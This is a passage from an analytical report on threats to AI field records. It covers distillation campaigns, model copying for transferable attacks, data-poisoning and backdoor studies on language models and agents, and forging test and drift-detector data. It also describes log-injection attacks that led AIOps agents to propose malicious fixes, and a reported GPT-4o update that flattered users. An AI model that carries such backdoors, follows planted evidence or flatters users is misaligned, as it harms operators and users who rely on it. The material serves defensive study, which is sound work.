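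| Moonshot AI | Ten days, dates not given | Almost 300,000 relayed customer requests, 5,380 accounts | Anthropic's September report, in Tom's Hardware |
| Operators, some linked to Moonshot AI | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, not all necessarily successful | OpenAI's post, in Tom's Hardware |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | NSA, CISA and FBI |

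The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A busy customer could easily send that many, which helps explain why Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt.

All of these figures come from the US government or from the companies that say their models were copied, and outsiders cannot check them. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. These dates cannot be right unless the list covers later updates of V3 and R1. R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month after that.

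China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the accusation against it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American companies are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

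A Reuters review provides more independent evidence that distillation is widespread. It covered over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to write answers and code, which Chinese developers use to train smaller models. The review is not evidence for the specific numbers or the allegations of fraud. According to the article, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

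These campaigns are better evidence that input-output pairs are valuable than that stolen logs are, because the accused companies mostly chose the questions themselves. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which someone reading old logs could not have done. Moonshot's relayed requests are more like field records, because they apparently came from customers with their own tasks.

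Several campaigns also sought intermediate states, such as a model's reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it had already completed. This reasoning is text, so a copycat model can learn from it as worked examples, but it doesn't provide equations for the original model's weights. OpenAI says that the operators in its case did not compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. However, Tom's Hardware reports that one of the gaps OpenAI closed had allowed someone who already held another user's encrypted reasoning to recover the contents. Records stolen in encrypted form can therefore become readable later.

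Defences against distillation may do little to protect stored records. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Anthropic says its newer safeguards have cut harvested data by about 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Both measures act on live queries, but a stolen archive contains the unaltered answers the company gave to genuine customers.

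### From a copy to an attack on the original

An attacker who has a copy of a model can test millions of altered inputs in private and then submit only the most promising one to the original. The attack succeeds if it transfers, meaning that an input designed to fool the copy also fools the original.

A linear model shows why even an imperfect copy can help. Let d be the difference between the original's weights for "truck" and its weights for "road", and let d′ be the same difference in the copy. The attacker alters a picture by an amount ε in the direction that most reduces the copy's preference for "truck". The original's preference for "truck" then falls by

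ε × ‖d‖ × cos θ

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, and θ is the angle between d and d′. With an exact copy, cos θ is 1 and the alteration has its full effect. If cos θ is 0.8, the attacker needs an alteration 1.25 times as large to achieve the same result. If it is 0, the alteration has no effect on the original. In a deep network the most damaging direction changes from one input to another, so the copy has to resemble the original near the particular picture that the attacker wants to alter.

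Duddu and colleagues report that transfer is more effective when the copy behaves more like the original, when the two have similar architectures, and when the attacker's data resemble the original's training data. Field records can help with all three, because they contain the original's behaviour, they may reveal facts about its architecture such as its width, and makers often train later versions on them.

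Porter and colleagues warn that an attack built against an earlier model may still work after an update, and they recommend that testers measure how well old attacks work on new versions. Records stolen from a retired version might therefore still be useful to an attacker.

An attacker may not need a copy if the records include corrections. The drone technician's correction, for example, shows that a nest on a pylon can fool the model. The maker's collection of hard cases is the most convenient source, because engineers have already picked out the inputs that cause trouble. For an attacker who only wants the system to fail, a few hundred corrected mistakes could be more useful than a million ordinary records.

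### What the records leave out

The linear example supports IDA's claim that a reader could "at least partially reverse engineer" a system, and shows how a recovery can be partial. Suppose the classifier's twentieth input is 1 at night and 0 by day, and every logged flight took place by day. The three weights on that input are always multiplied by zero, so they never affect a logged score. From raw scores the thief can recover the other 60 of the 63 parameters exactly, but no number of daytime records would reveal these three, which determine how the drone's behaviour changes after dark.

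Deep networks have the same limitation on a larger scale. Some units may respond only to smoke, snow or an unfamiliar vehicle. If no logged input activates them, the records barely constrain their weights, and a copy trained on those records may do anything when given such an input. Testing the copy on held-out records will not expose the problem because they lack those situations too. A backdoor would also stay hidden unless someone had used its trigger while the system was recording.

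Records can be incomplete even for situations that did occur. A chatbot's answer may depend on hidden instructions or earlier messages that the log omits. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so one logged reply shows what the model could write but not how likely that reply was. If an archive mixes records from several versions of a model, the thief has to sort them by version, because no single set of weights will fit them all. A safety rule in separate software, such as a ban on flying near an airport, leaves no trace in the records until a drone reaches the limit.

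Militaries can keep some behaviours out of the logs by not using them in peacetime. IDA's proposal that units log what they would have done with riskier abilities would undermine this precaution, because a thief could learn from the logs how a fighter selects targets before it had ever attacked one.

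## How false records poison training

An attacker might get false records into the next model's training data by breaking into the archive, taking control of some units, submitting false feedback as an ordinary user, or staging scenes for uncompromised units to record. Feedback and staged scenes require no intrusion, so a company with excellent computer security can still train on false records.

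### Routes into the training data

An intruder in the archive has the most freedom, because the archive holds the inputs, the labels and the technicians' corrections together. But an outsider can sometimes change a collection without breaking in. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its pictures after the collection's makers have checked them. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), altering 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. A fleet's maker would run a similar risk if its archive pointed to files on servers it did not control.

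An attacker who controls a unit can forge whatever that unit sends. The researchers who broke into Tesla's Autopilot computer also extracted the key that identifies it to Tesla's servers, and someone with such a key could presumably send forged records as that car. Encrypting the link would not help, because the forged records would be encrypted like any others. If units train locally and send back model changes instead of records, the attacker can forge those too.

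Ordinary users can add to the training data of any system that learns from their ratings. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how attackers could repeatedly elicit biased answers from a chatbot and give them a thumbs-up to shift its behaviour over time. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that learns from feedback which airlines its users prefer. An airline with enough false accounts could presumably teach the assistant to favour its own flights.

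People who stage scenes control what the camera sees but usually not the label. If a technician recognises a fake insulator and labels it as fake, the next model learns the right answer from the record. But correct labels can also teach a model a false pattern. If someone ties orange ribbons to many undamaged pylons and the technician correctly labels them undamaged, the next model may learn to treat a ribbon as a sign that a pylon is undamaged. It could then miss damage on a pylon that has a ribbon. The effect would probably be weak if the model already recognised undamaged pylons easily, since the ribbons would do little to improve its answers during training.

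### Poisoning as a problem within a problem

Call the honest records D and the false ones P. The developer's training program, which cannot tell them apart, finds

w*(P) = the w that minimises Σ loss over D + Σ loss over P

The attacker cannot choose w, only P. Let A(w) measure how far a model with weights w falls short of what the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for the P that makes

A(w*(P))

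as small as possible. Researchers call this a bilevel problem, because one minimisation sits inside another. Solving it exactly is usually impractical, since the attacker would have to train a new model to test each candidate set of false records.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a shortcut called gradient matching. A record's gradient gives the direction in which training on that record pushes the weights. The attacker works out which direction would advance the attack, then adjusts the false records until their gradients point almost the same way. The attacker needs a model to compute these gradients. A copy built from stolen records might be enough, so read access can help an attacker who also has write access.

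A model with a single weight shows how honest records resist. Suppose the drone's maker estimates the normal temperature of a cable joint by averaging its records, and 990 honest records average 40°C. An attacker with ten false records wants the estimate to be 45°C. Each false record must then read 540°C, because

(990 × 40 + 10 × 540) / 1,000 = 45

An engineer would notice a joint recorded at 540°C. More honest data makes this attack harder because the false values must be more extreme. With 9,990 honest records, they would have to be 5,040°C.

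Honest data gives no such protection when it has no bearing on the attacker's aim. In the earlier example of a log made only by day, the weights on the "night" input never affected a score. A backdoor's trigger works the same way. Suppose a linear model has an extra input, t, with weight v, and t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In every honest record t is 0, so v × t is 0 and only the false records determine v, however many honest ones there are. If the developer fits this model exactly by least squares, one false record is enough to set v to the value the attacker wants. Deep networks need more false records, partly because they must first learn to detect the trigger and partly because training stops short of an exact fit.

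How much the honest records counteract an attack therefore depends on the attacker's aim. General degradation, which makes a model worse at everything, conflicts with the honest records almost everywhere, and an ordinary test would probably reveal it. A targeted error affects a narrow group of inputs, such as nests on one design of pylon, so only the honest records of that group counteract it. Honest records counteract a backdoor least. Duddu and colleagues describe a further aim, making the model memorise more of its training data, which makes it easier for someone else to tell whether a particular record was part of that data.

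### Moving the boundary a little at a time

A system that updates itself continually may also be vulnerable to gradual change. Imagine a detector that represents each record as a point and accepts it if it lies within a radius r of a centre c. After accepting a point x, the detector moves its centre a thousandth of the way towards it:

new c = c + (x − c) / 1,000

A false point at the edge of the accepted region is a distance r from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/1,000. The region moves with the centre, and the attacker places the next point at the new edge. After about 1,000 points in the same direction, the centre has moved by r. The detector now accepts points almost 2r from the original centre, even though every false point passed the same check as the genuine ones.

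Honest records slow this down by pulling the centre back. Suppose they all lie at the original centre and a share p of the accepted points is false. On average, the centre stops moving at a distance of

r × p / (1 − p)

If a tenth of the points are false, the detector's center stops at a distance of r/9 from the honest records. If more than half are false, the center eventually moves further than r from the honest records, and the detector starts rejecting them, so they no longer counteract the attacker's points. With 60 percent false, this takes about 2,750 accepted points.

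The fixed weight of 1/1,000 also helps the attacker, because it lets false records replace old ones faster than a plain average would. In a plain average of everything the detector had ever accepted, each new point would count for less than the one before. Starting from 1,000 honest records, an attacker would need about 1,720 false points in a row to move the centre by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. With the fixed weight, moving it three radii takes only 3,000. Engineers choose the fixed weight so that a detector can keep up with real changes, such as a new season or a new camera.

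Real systems have similar weaknesses. Some firewalls learn which requests to allow from live web traffic, and *WAPP* (2026) notes that malicious requests accepted during learning can influence the resulting rules. *The Like Trap* (2026) tested a gradual attack on AI agents that "like" posts in a recommendation system by planting 200 posts in five stages. The agents liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, while posts from the last stage mostly appeared later. The attack is only a partial parallel to poisoned training because it changed what the agents saw, not their weights.

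### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

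With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it. One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

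Retraining an existing model is closer to what a fleet's maker does between versions, and Souly and colleagues found the same pattern there. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of false examples, increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

This is strong evidence that a larger archive does not dilute a simple backdoor. The evidence is weaker for complicated behaviour, since writing gibberish is easy to learn. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. They studied text, so the number may differ for pictures.

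### Feedback from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can poison a chatbot by rating its answers, even though the user cannot write them. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. After the provider trains on these ratings, the model is more likely to produce the false statement, even when nobody asks for a random choice.

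The researchers simulated this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 feedback records, 200 of them false. One set of false records described an invented animal called a wag. Before the attack, the model chose the false description in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in up to 65 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In another test, on false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34 percent of the time before the attack and 73 percent afterwards, even with only 100 false records mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones.

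The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to its original answers about wags and financial news even when 40 percent of the feedback was false, in sets of up to 5,000 records. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false records out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16 percent of the time. But when the task was writing code, the original 200 false records led the model to include a particular security flaw in 60 percent of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows.

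The attack's effect also depends on the training method. The main results come from KTO, which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report only 11 percent for multiple-choice questions and 5 percent for open ones. These figures suggest that DPO was far less vulnerable, although the researchers call the effects comparable. They assembled the feedback sets for all the experiments themselves, so it is unclear how well the attack would work against a provider that limits the number of ratings per account.

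### Retraining on what a deployed system encounters

Some safety filters learn from attacks that have already succeeded. When a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules, the developer collects it, generates variations and retrains the filter to recognise them. This process resembles a fleet's pipeline, but it moves faster and the people supplying the records are often hostile. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses such a system among its safeguards.

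Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the retrained filter block harmless requests of a chosen kind. They tested the attack on an openly available filter from Meta with 12 billion parameters. They needed only 18 false samples, which the system expanded by generating variations until they made up at most 1 percent of the 6,000 training examples. The filter then blocked up to 100 percent of harmless requests of the targeted kind, such as multiple-choice questions, compared with almost none after retraining on clean data.

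In tests on five academic subjects, the poisoned filters blocked an average of 77.8 percent of harmless questions on the targeted subject but only 4.7 percent on others. A maker who looked only at the overall error rate could easily miss such narrow damage.

The attack relied on the component that generates the variations. When the researchers replaced it with a model hardened against manipulation, false alarms on legal questions fell from 98 percent to zero. They expect a more adaptable attacker could get past this protection but did not demonstrate this. They tested their own reconstruction of the system rather than a working product. Before publishing, they told the companies they thought might be affected.

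### Whether later clean training removes the poison

Developers usually train a language model in several stages before releasing it, first on general text, then on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Clean data at a later stage could undo damage from false records at an earlier one.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They altered 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, which created a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training then reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

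The backdoor returned when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. For the smallest model, Sanderson and colleagues combined about 23 false examples at the first stage with false entries in at most 1 percent of the preference data, and the attack succeeded nearly every time. An attacker who could poison only the preference data needed false entries in 2 percent of it. With PPO, another method of preference training, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked. This is a serious concern for a fleet whose maker repeatedly trains on new records, because an attacker with lasting write access can add false ones to every round.

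In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor that survived three clean training stages. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it false, and then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned agent would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a folder path that contained a particular company's name and could appear naturally in a user's request. The other was an odd string of characters that the attacker had to plant where the agent would read it.

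| Model size | Success with the folder path | Success with the odd string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the attacker's command, and they did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

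Hu and colleagues reduced the false text to 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, in a single run with the largest model and the odd string. The attack still worked, but on only 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in the matching run at 0.1 percent (by proportion, about 500,000 documents). Ten times the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish in the fixed-number result therefore produced this more complicated behaviour only rarely.

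The two studies of later training may disagree because their clean training stages taught different things. Sanderson's backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and the preference data was about those requests. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the later stages taught agents to use tools, and nothing in that training contradicted the false rule about the trigger. If this explanation is right, clean retraining reliably removes a backdoor only when it covers the behaviour the attacker has changed. A developer who does not know about the backdoor cannot be sure that the retraining covers that behaviour.

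Larger models are sometimes harder to clean and sometimes easier. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used false text to make models favour one company over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. After training on clean example answers, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. The backdoors of Hu and colleagues, however, grew stronger with model size. Ordinary text about the two companies can counteract a general preference, unlike a response to a trigger.

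### How much the attacker has to know

These experiments may assume too capable an attacker, since an outsider seldom knows how a maker filters its records, who labels them or how it trains the next model. *WAPP* cites a scheme by Suciu and colleagues, called FAIL, for describing an attacker's knowledge and abilities. FAIL covers which input features the attacker knows about, whether they know the training algorithm, which training instances they have seen, and which features they can change, known as leverage.

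Some attacks do depend on knowing how the developer trains the model. Goldstein's attack used altered pictures of frogs, and the number it needed depended on how much of the network the developer retrained. An attacker who guessed this wrongly could have supplied far too few.

Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know the model, the rest of the training data or the format in which the finished agent would receive its instructions. They compared false documents that imitated conversations with an agent, using 32 publicly known formats but not the developer's, with documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose, as a manual might. Not knowing the format was a serious problem only for the imitated conversations. In the largest model, the folder-path trigger succeeded 3.2 percent of the time after training on them and 92.7 percent after training on the prose.

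*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that works whichever model the developer trains. The attack also survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every record. Knowing exactly how the attacker made the false records did not help the defender remove them.

Filtering still reduces how many false records get through. Graf and colleagues estimated what would happen to text posted in the comment sections of web pages. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages in a large public web archive. The software that extracts text kept 71.9 percent of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters of a typical training pipeline. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

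0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work at all, because their main content never appears in the extracted text. An attacker who did not know this would have wasted the whole effort.

The same reasoning applies to a fleet. Suppose the survey drone takes ten frames a second and its maker keeps one frame in 1,000 for training. An attacker who wants 250 frames in the next training set has to get 250,000 onto the drones' memory cards, which takes almost seven hours of filming. If the maker removes near-duplicates, filming one staged scene for that long would not be enough, and the attacker would have to vary the scenes or reach many drones. If the maker keeps mainly the frames its model handles poorly, it could keep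 frames from a well-chosen scene much more often than one in 1,000.

Human labelling blocks some attack routes better than others. A technician who checks every picture will catch most false labels sent by a hijacked drone, but not the misleading ribbons, because the labels on those pictures are correct. With user feedback, the attacker's rating is itself the label, and perhaps nobody checks it.

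### Attempts on live systems

The experiments above took place in laboratories. Public evidence of poisoning outside them is much thinner, and the best-known cases involve feedback.

Gmail users can report mistakes made by its spam filter, and the filter is trained on their reports. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that spammers regularly tried to poison the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but his account does not show that any succeeded.

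Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but less clear case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Users could get Tay to repeat whatever they typed, which produced some of its worst messages. Repeating a message requires no change to the model, so it is uncertain how much of Tay's behaviour came from learning.

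Feedback can also change a model for all users when no attacker is involved. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an adversary poisoning a military system's training data. IDA's report warns of the danger but describes no incident. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, because a military that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, and a backdoor could go unnoticed until an enemy used its trigger.

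## How false records corrupt testing and monitoring

IDA warns that an adversary with write access can also poison evaluation. Developers may then train a model on uncorrupted data and still release a bad version because the evidence about it is false. In one respect, this attack takes less skill than poisoning the training data, because the attacker only has to stop testers from finding an existing weakness rather than create a new one.

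### A bad model that passes its test

Suppose the survey drone's maker releases a new vision model only if it gets at most 1 percent of 10,000 field cases wrong. The candidate's true error rate is 2 percent, or 200 cases. An intruder in the archive finds 100 pictures of cracked insulators that the model calls nests, and changes the recorded right answer to "nest". The model's mistakes now match the records, and its measured error is

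(200 − 100) / 10,000 = 1%

The maker releases the model, which goes on making twice as many errors as the rule allows.

The intruder has changed 1 percent of the labels, which could easily pass for carelessness, since *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) reports that accidental errors may affect as much as 30 percent of a data set. But accidental errors usually make a model look worse. If labellers swapped 100 labels at random in a test with two possible answers, about 98 swaps would make correct answers look wrong and about two would hide real errors, raising the error count from 200 to about 296. To lower the count, the intruder has to find out which cases the candidate gets wrong, perhaps by running a copy of it or by studying the previous version's corrected mistakes.

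Deleting hard cases works almost as well and leaves no false label for a reviewer to find. After the intruder deletes d of the errors, the measured rate is

(200 − d) / (10,000 − d)

which drops below 1 percent when d reaches 102. Deletion also requires less precise knowledge. Suppose 1,000 of the pictures show nests, and 150 of the 200 errors are among them. Relabelling all 1,000 would turn 850 correct answers into errors. Deleting all 1,000 leaves 50 errors in 9,000 cases, or 0.56 percent. An attacker who can only add records could get the candidate through by adding 10,000 easy pictures that the model labels correctly, since 200 errors in 20,000 cases is also 1 percent.

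The same methods can block a good model. If a candidate makes 50 errors, an intruder can make it fail by turning just 51 correct answers into apparent errors. The intruder can use almost any picture, because the model gets 99.5 percent of them right. The fleet then keeps flying the older version, whose weaknesses the attacker may already know.

The records the intruder has to forge depend on how the test works. If the maker runs the candidate on stored pictures, changing an old logged answer achieves nothing. In the shadow tests that IDA proposes, a fighter logs the attacks it would have chosen, and those logged decisions are the evidence, so forging them is enough.

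### When one archive supplies both training and test data

Developers often set aside a random share of their data for testing. This stops a model from scoring well by memorising its training examples, but it doesn't protect against false records in the archive, because the random draw puts some of them in the test set too.

In a hypothetical archive of 100,000 records, the maker reserves a tenth for testing. An attacker plants 1,000 pictures of cracked insulators, all of one make and labelled "undamaged". About 900 go into training and 100 into the test set of 10,000. A model that learns to call this make undamaged is marked right on those 100 pictures, while a model that still reports the cracks is marked wrong. If each makes 50 other errors, the poisoned model passes with a measured error rate of 0.5 percent, and the sound one fails with 1.5 percent.

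The maker therefore has to separate the two sets by source. Different drones, labellers and administrators should supply the test data, so that one intruder or one dishonest customer cannot reach both sets.

### Hiding a real change and faking a false one

Even a model that passed a test free of false records can get worse after release. The patterns it learned may no longer hold once snow falls or a power company installs a new kind of insulator. Engineers call this concept drift. A drift detector is a program that looks for it by comparing recent data with older data.

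*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) explains that drift detectors usually track either a model's errors or the statistical properties of its data. Detectors typically send two signals. A warning makes the system start saving recent records and training a replacement model on them, and a drift alarm makes it put the replacement into service.

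A simple detector might compare the latest 1,000 records with the previous 1,000 and raise an alarm when the error rates differ by more than two percentage points. The model makes 20 errors per 1,000 records in normal weather and 50 in snow, so a change from normal weather to snow raises the error rate by three points and triggers the alarm. An attacker can prevent the alarm by relabelling ten of the new errors as correct, which reduces the difference to exactly two points, or by adding ten apparent errors to the older records. To trigger a false alarm in normal weather, the attacker can make 21 correct answers look like errors.

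A false alarm causes needless retraining, but it can also do more lasting damage. Suppose the maker holds 100,000 records and 50 of the latest 1,000 are false. Those 50 make up 0.05 percent of the whole archive but 5 percent of the recent records on which the system trains the replacement. By limiting training to recent records, the alarm leaves out most of the honest data that might have counteracted the false records.

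An attacker can trigger some false alarms without access to labels. Korycki and Krawczyk note that a change in the inputs alone can cause an unnecessary adaptation, so staged scenes might be enough. They also warn that detectors can miss changes confined to a small part of the data. If one pylon design appears in 1 percent of records and the error rate on it jumps from 2 to 50 percent, the overall error rate rises by less than half a percentage point.

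According to Korycki and Krawczyk, existing detectors cannot tell malicious drift from genuine drift. Discarding odd records as noise is not enough, because an attacker can inject a consistent set of records that imitates a new pattern. They propose a detector that learns a compressed description of recent data and measures how badly new records fit it. Its training method limits the influence of corrupted records. They report that the detector was highly robust in their experiments. However, a detector that discounts unusual records may be slower to notice a sudden genuine change, such as the first snow of winter.

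### False log entries aimed at automated operators

A drift detector compares numbers, but some companies now use language-model agents that read the records themselves, diagnose faults in a computer system, and propose or carry out repairs. The industry calls this AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. The agents rely on telemetry, which consists of logs, performance measurements and traces of requests as they pass through the system.

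In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied what happens when that telemetry is false. The security writer Schneier calls their attack an "input integrity attack" in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*. The attacker has no access beyond the system's public website and does not know which agent or model the company runs.

The attack works because the log of a failed request often includes part of what the user sent. The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, such as those for pages that don't exist, and puts a message in the parts that the system is likely to log. The message contains a plausible cause for the errors and a harmful fix. In one example, the attacker blames the missing pages on an outdated web server and recommends an upgrade from a software source they control. The burst of failed requests also triggers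 the alert that starts the agent. On a test social network, 120 requests left 29 contaminated entries in the telemetry.

Pasquini and colleagues tried the attack on three demonstration applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attempt succeeded if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

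The attack succeeded in 90 percent of trials on average.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Downgrade to a version with known flaws | 93% |
| Install from a malicious source | 88% |
| Weaken a security setting | 88% |

The hotel service was the hardest target because it recorded only the web addresses that users requested, which garbled the message. The attack's success rate there is slightly uncertain because the paper also reports 13 failures, which in 60 trials would make the rate 78 percent. The newer model resisted better, but even with the more elaborate agent design it proposed the attacker's fix 82.2 percent of the time. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

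The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, in which planted text tries to override the agent's instructions, on the easiest set-up. None worked, and in more than half of the runs the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious. This helps to explain why the new attack succeeded, since the agent had learned to distrust planted instructions but still accepted false evidence that seemed to help with its task. Three existing tools for detecting prompt injection consistently missed the new attack. In one test, the agent added the server's exact version number to the false diagnosis, which the attacker had not supplied and which would make the report more convincing to a human reviewer.

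The proposed defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' words from the telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the company attacks its own system with a harmless marker word and looks for every entry that contains it. A language model then writes templates that match these entries and identify the fields an outsider can fill. During operation, the tool replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still notice when one user causes many errors. Human operators keep the original log. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with the tool in place, none succeeded.

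The tool fails if the company overlooks an entry point or if the telemetry has too little structure for a template. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who can tamper with the agent's other sources. It works well for IT operations because an agent can usually repair a server without knowing what a stranger typed. Outsiders can also alter what a drone's camera sees, but replacing a misread picture with "Image#12" would remove the evidence an agent needs to investigate the error, along with the threat.

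A fleet's maker might still use such an agent to read error reports and decide when to withdraw an update. The high success rate for downgrades is worrying because a few false reports could lead the agent to restore a version with a known weakness.

### After an accident

Investigators use field records to decide whether a sound system met a rare situation or a faulty system failed in a way it would repeat. One altered number can change their conclusion. Suppose a drone warns its pilot about a cable 10 seconds into a recording and hits the cable at 14 seconds. The pilot had four seconds to react and may be blamed. If someone changes the time of the warning to 13.5 seconds, the pilot appears to have had only half a second, and suspicion shifts to the drone's maker.

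Missing or altered records can hide the fault. Without the vision model's scores, investigators cannot tell whether the model failed to detect the cable or another module failed to act on its warning. If someone replaces a clear frame with a blurred one, the maker may conclude that the lens was dirty, clean the lenses, and leave the faulty model running in every other drone.

The pilot's employer or the drone's maker could falsify the records, as could an outside attacker. The employer has the memory card and the maker has the archive, and either may prefer one explanation of the accident. Tamper-evident storage can reveal later changes, but it cannot recover data that the drone never recorded.

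Investigators can also run the logged input through the same version of the model. If the result differs from the logged answer, someone may have changed the input or the answer. This check requires the maker to keep every released version and be able to reproduce its calculations exactly. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because an intruder with a copy of the model could have computed the correct answer for a false input and logged both.

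### Checks from outside the archive

The best protection against a falsified test is evidence beyond the same intruder's reach. One source is a sealed test set that a separate team collects with its own drones, labels, and opens only to judge a release. It can be much smaller than the main test. With 1,000 cases and a limit of ten errors, a model with a true error rate of 2 percent would pass only about once in 100 attempts, and a model with a true rate of 0.5 percent would fail about as rarely.

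The maker has to pay for the extra flights and labels, and cannot use those cases for training. The test set also becomes outdated as conditions change, and less reliable if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. A small set may contain only a few examples of any one pylon design. The separate source also needs protection. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* points out that data from a trusted supplier can be tampered with on the way, or may already be wrong before it is sent.

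In independent labelling, a second person labels each picture without seeing the first label. At half a minute a picture, repeating all 10,000 labels would take about 83 hours. A random sample of 300 would take two and a half hours and would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the intruder's 100 false labels. A single disagreement is weak evidence of tampering if honest labellers often disagree, so reviewers should also check how the corrections change the model's score. Correcting accidental errors mostly makes the model look better, whereas correcting the intruder's labels always makes it look worse. This difference is less clear when people and the model find the same pictures difficult. Relabelling cannot detect deleted cases, but the maker can look for those by comparing the archive with outside information. For example, if it rained on a fifth of the flying days but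 almost no pictures show rain, the maker should investigate why.

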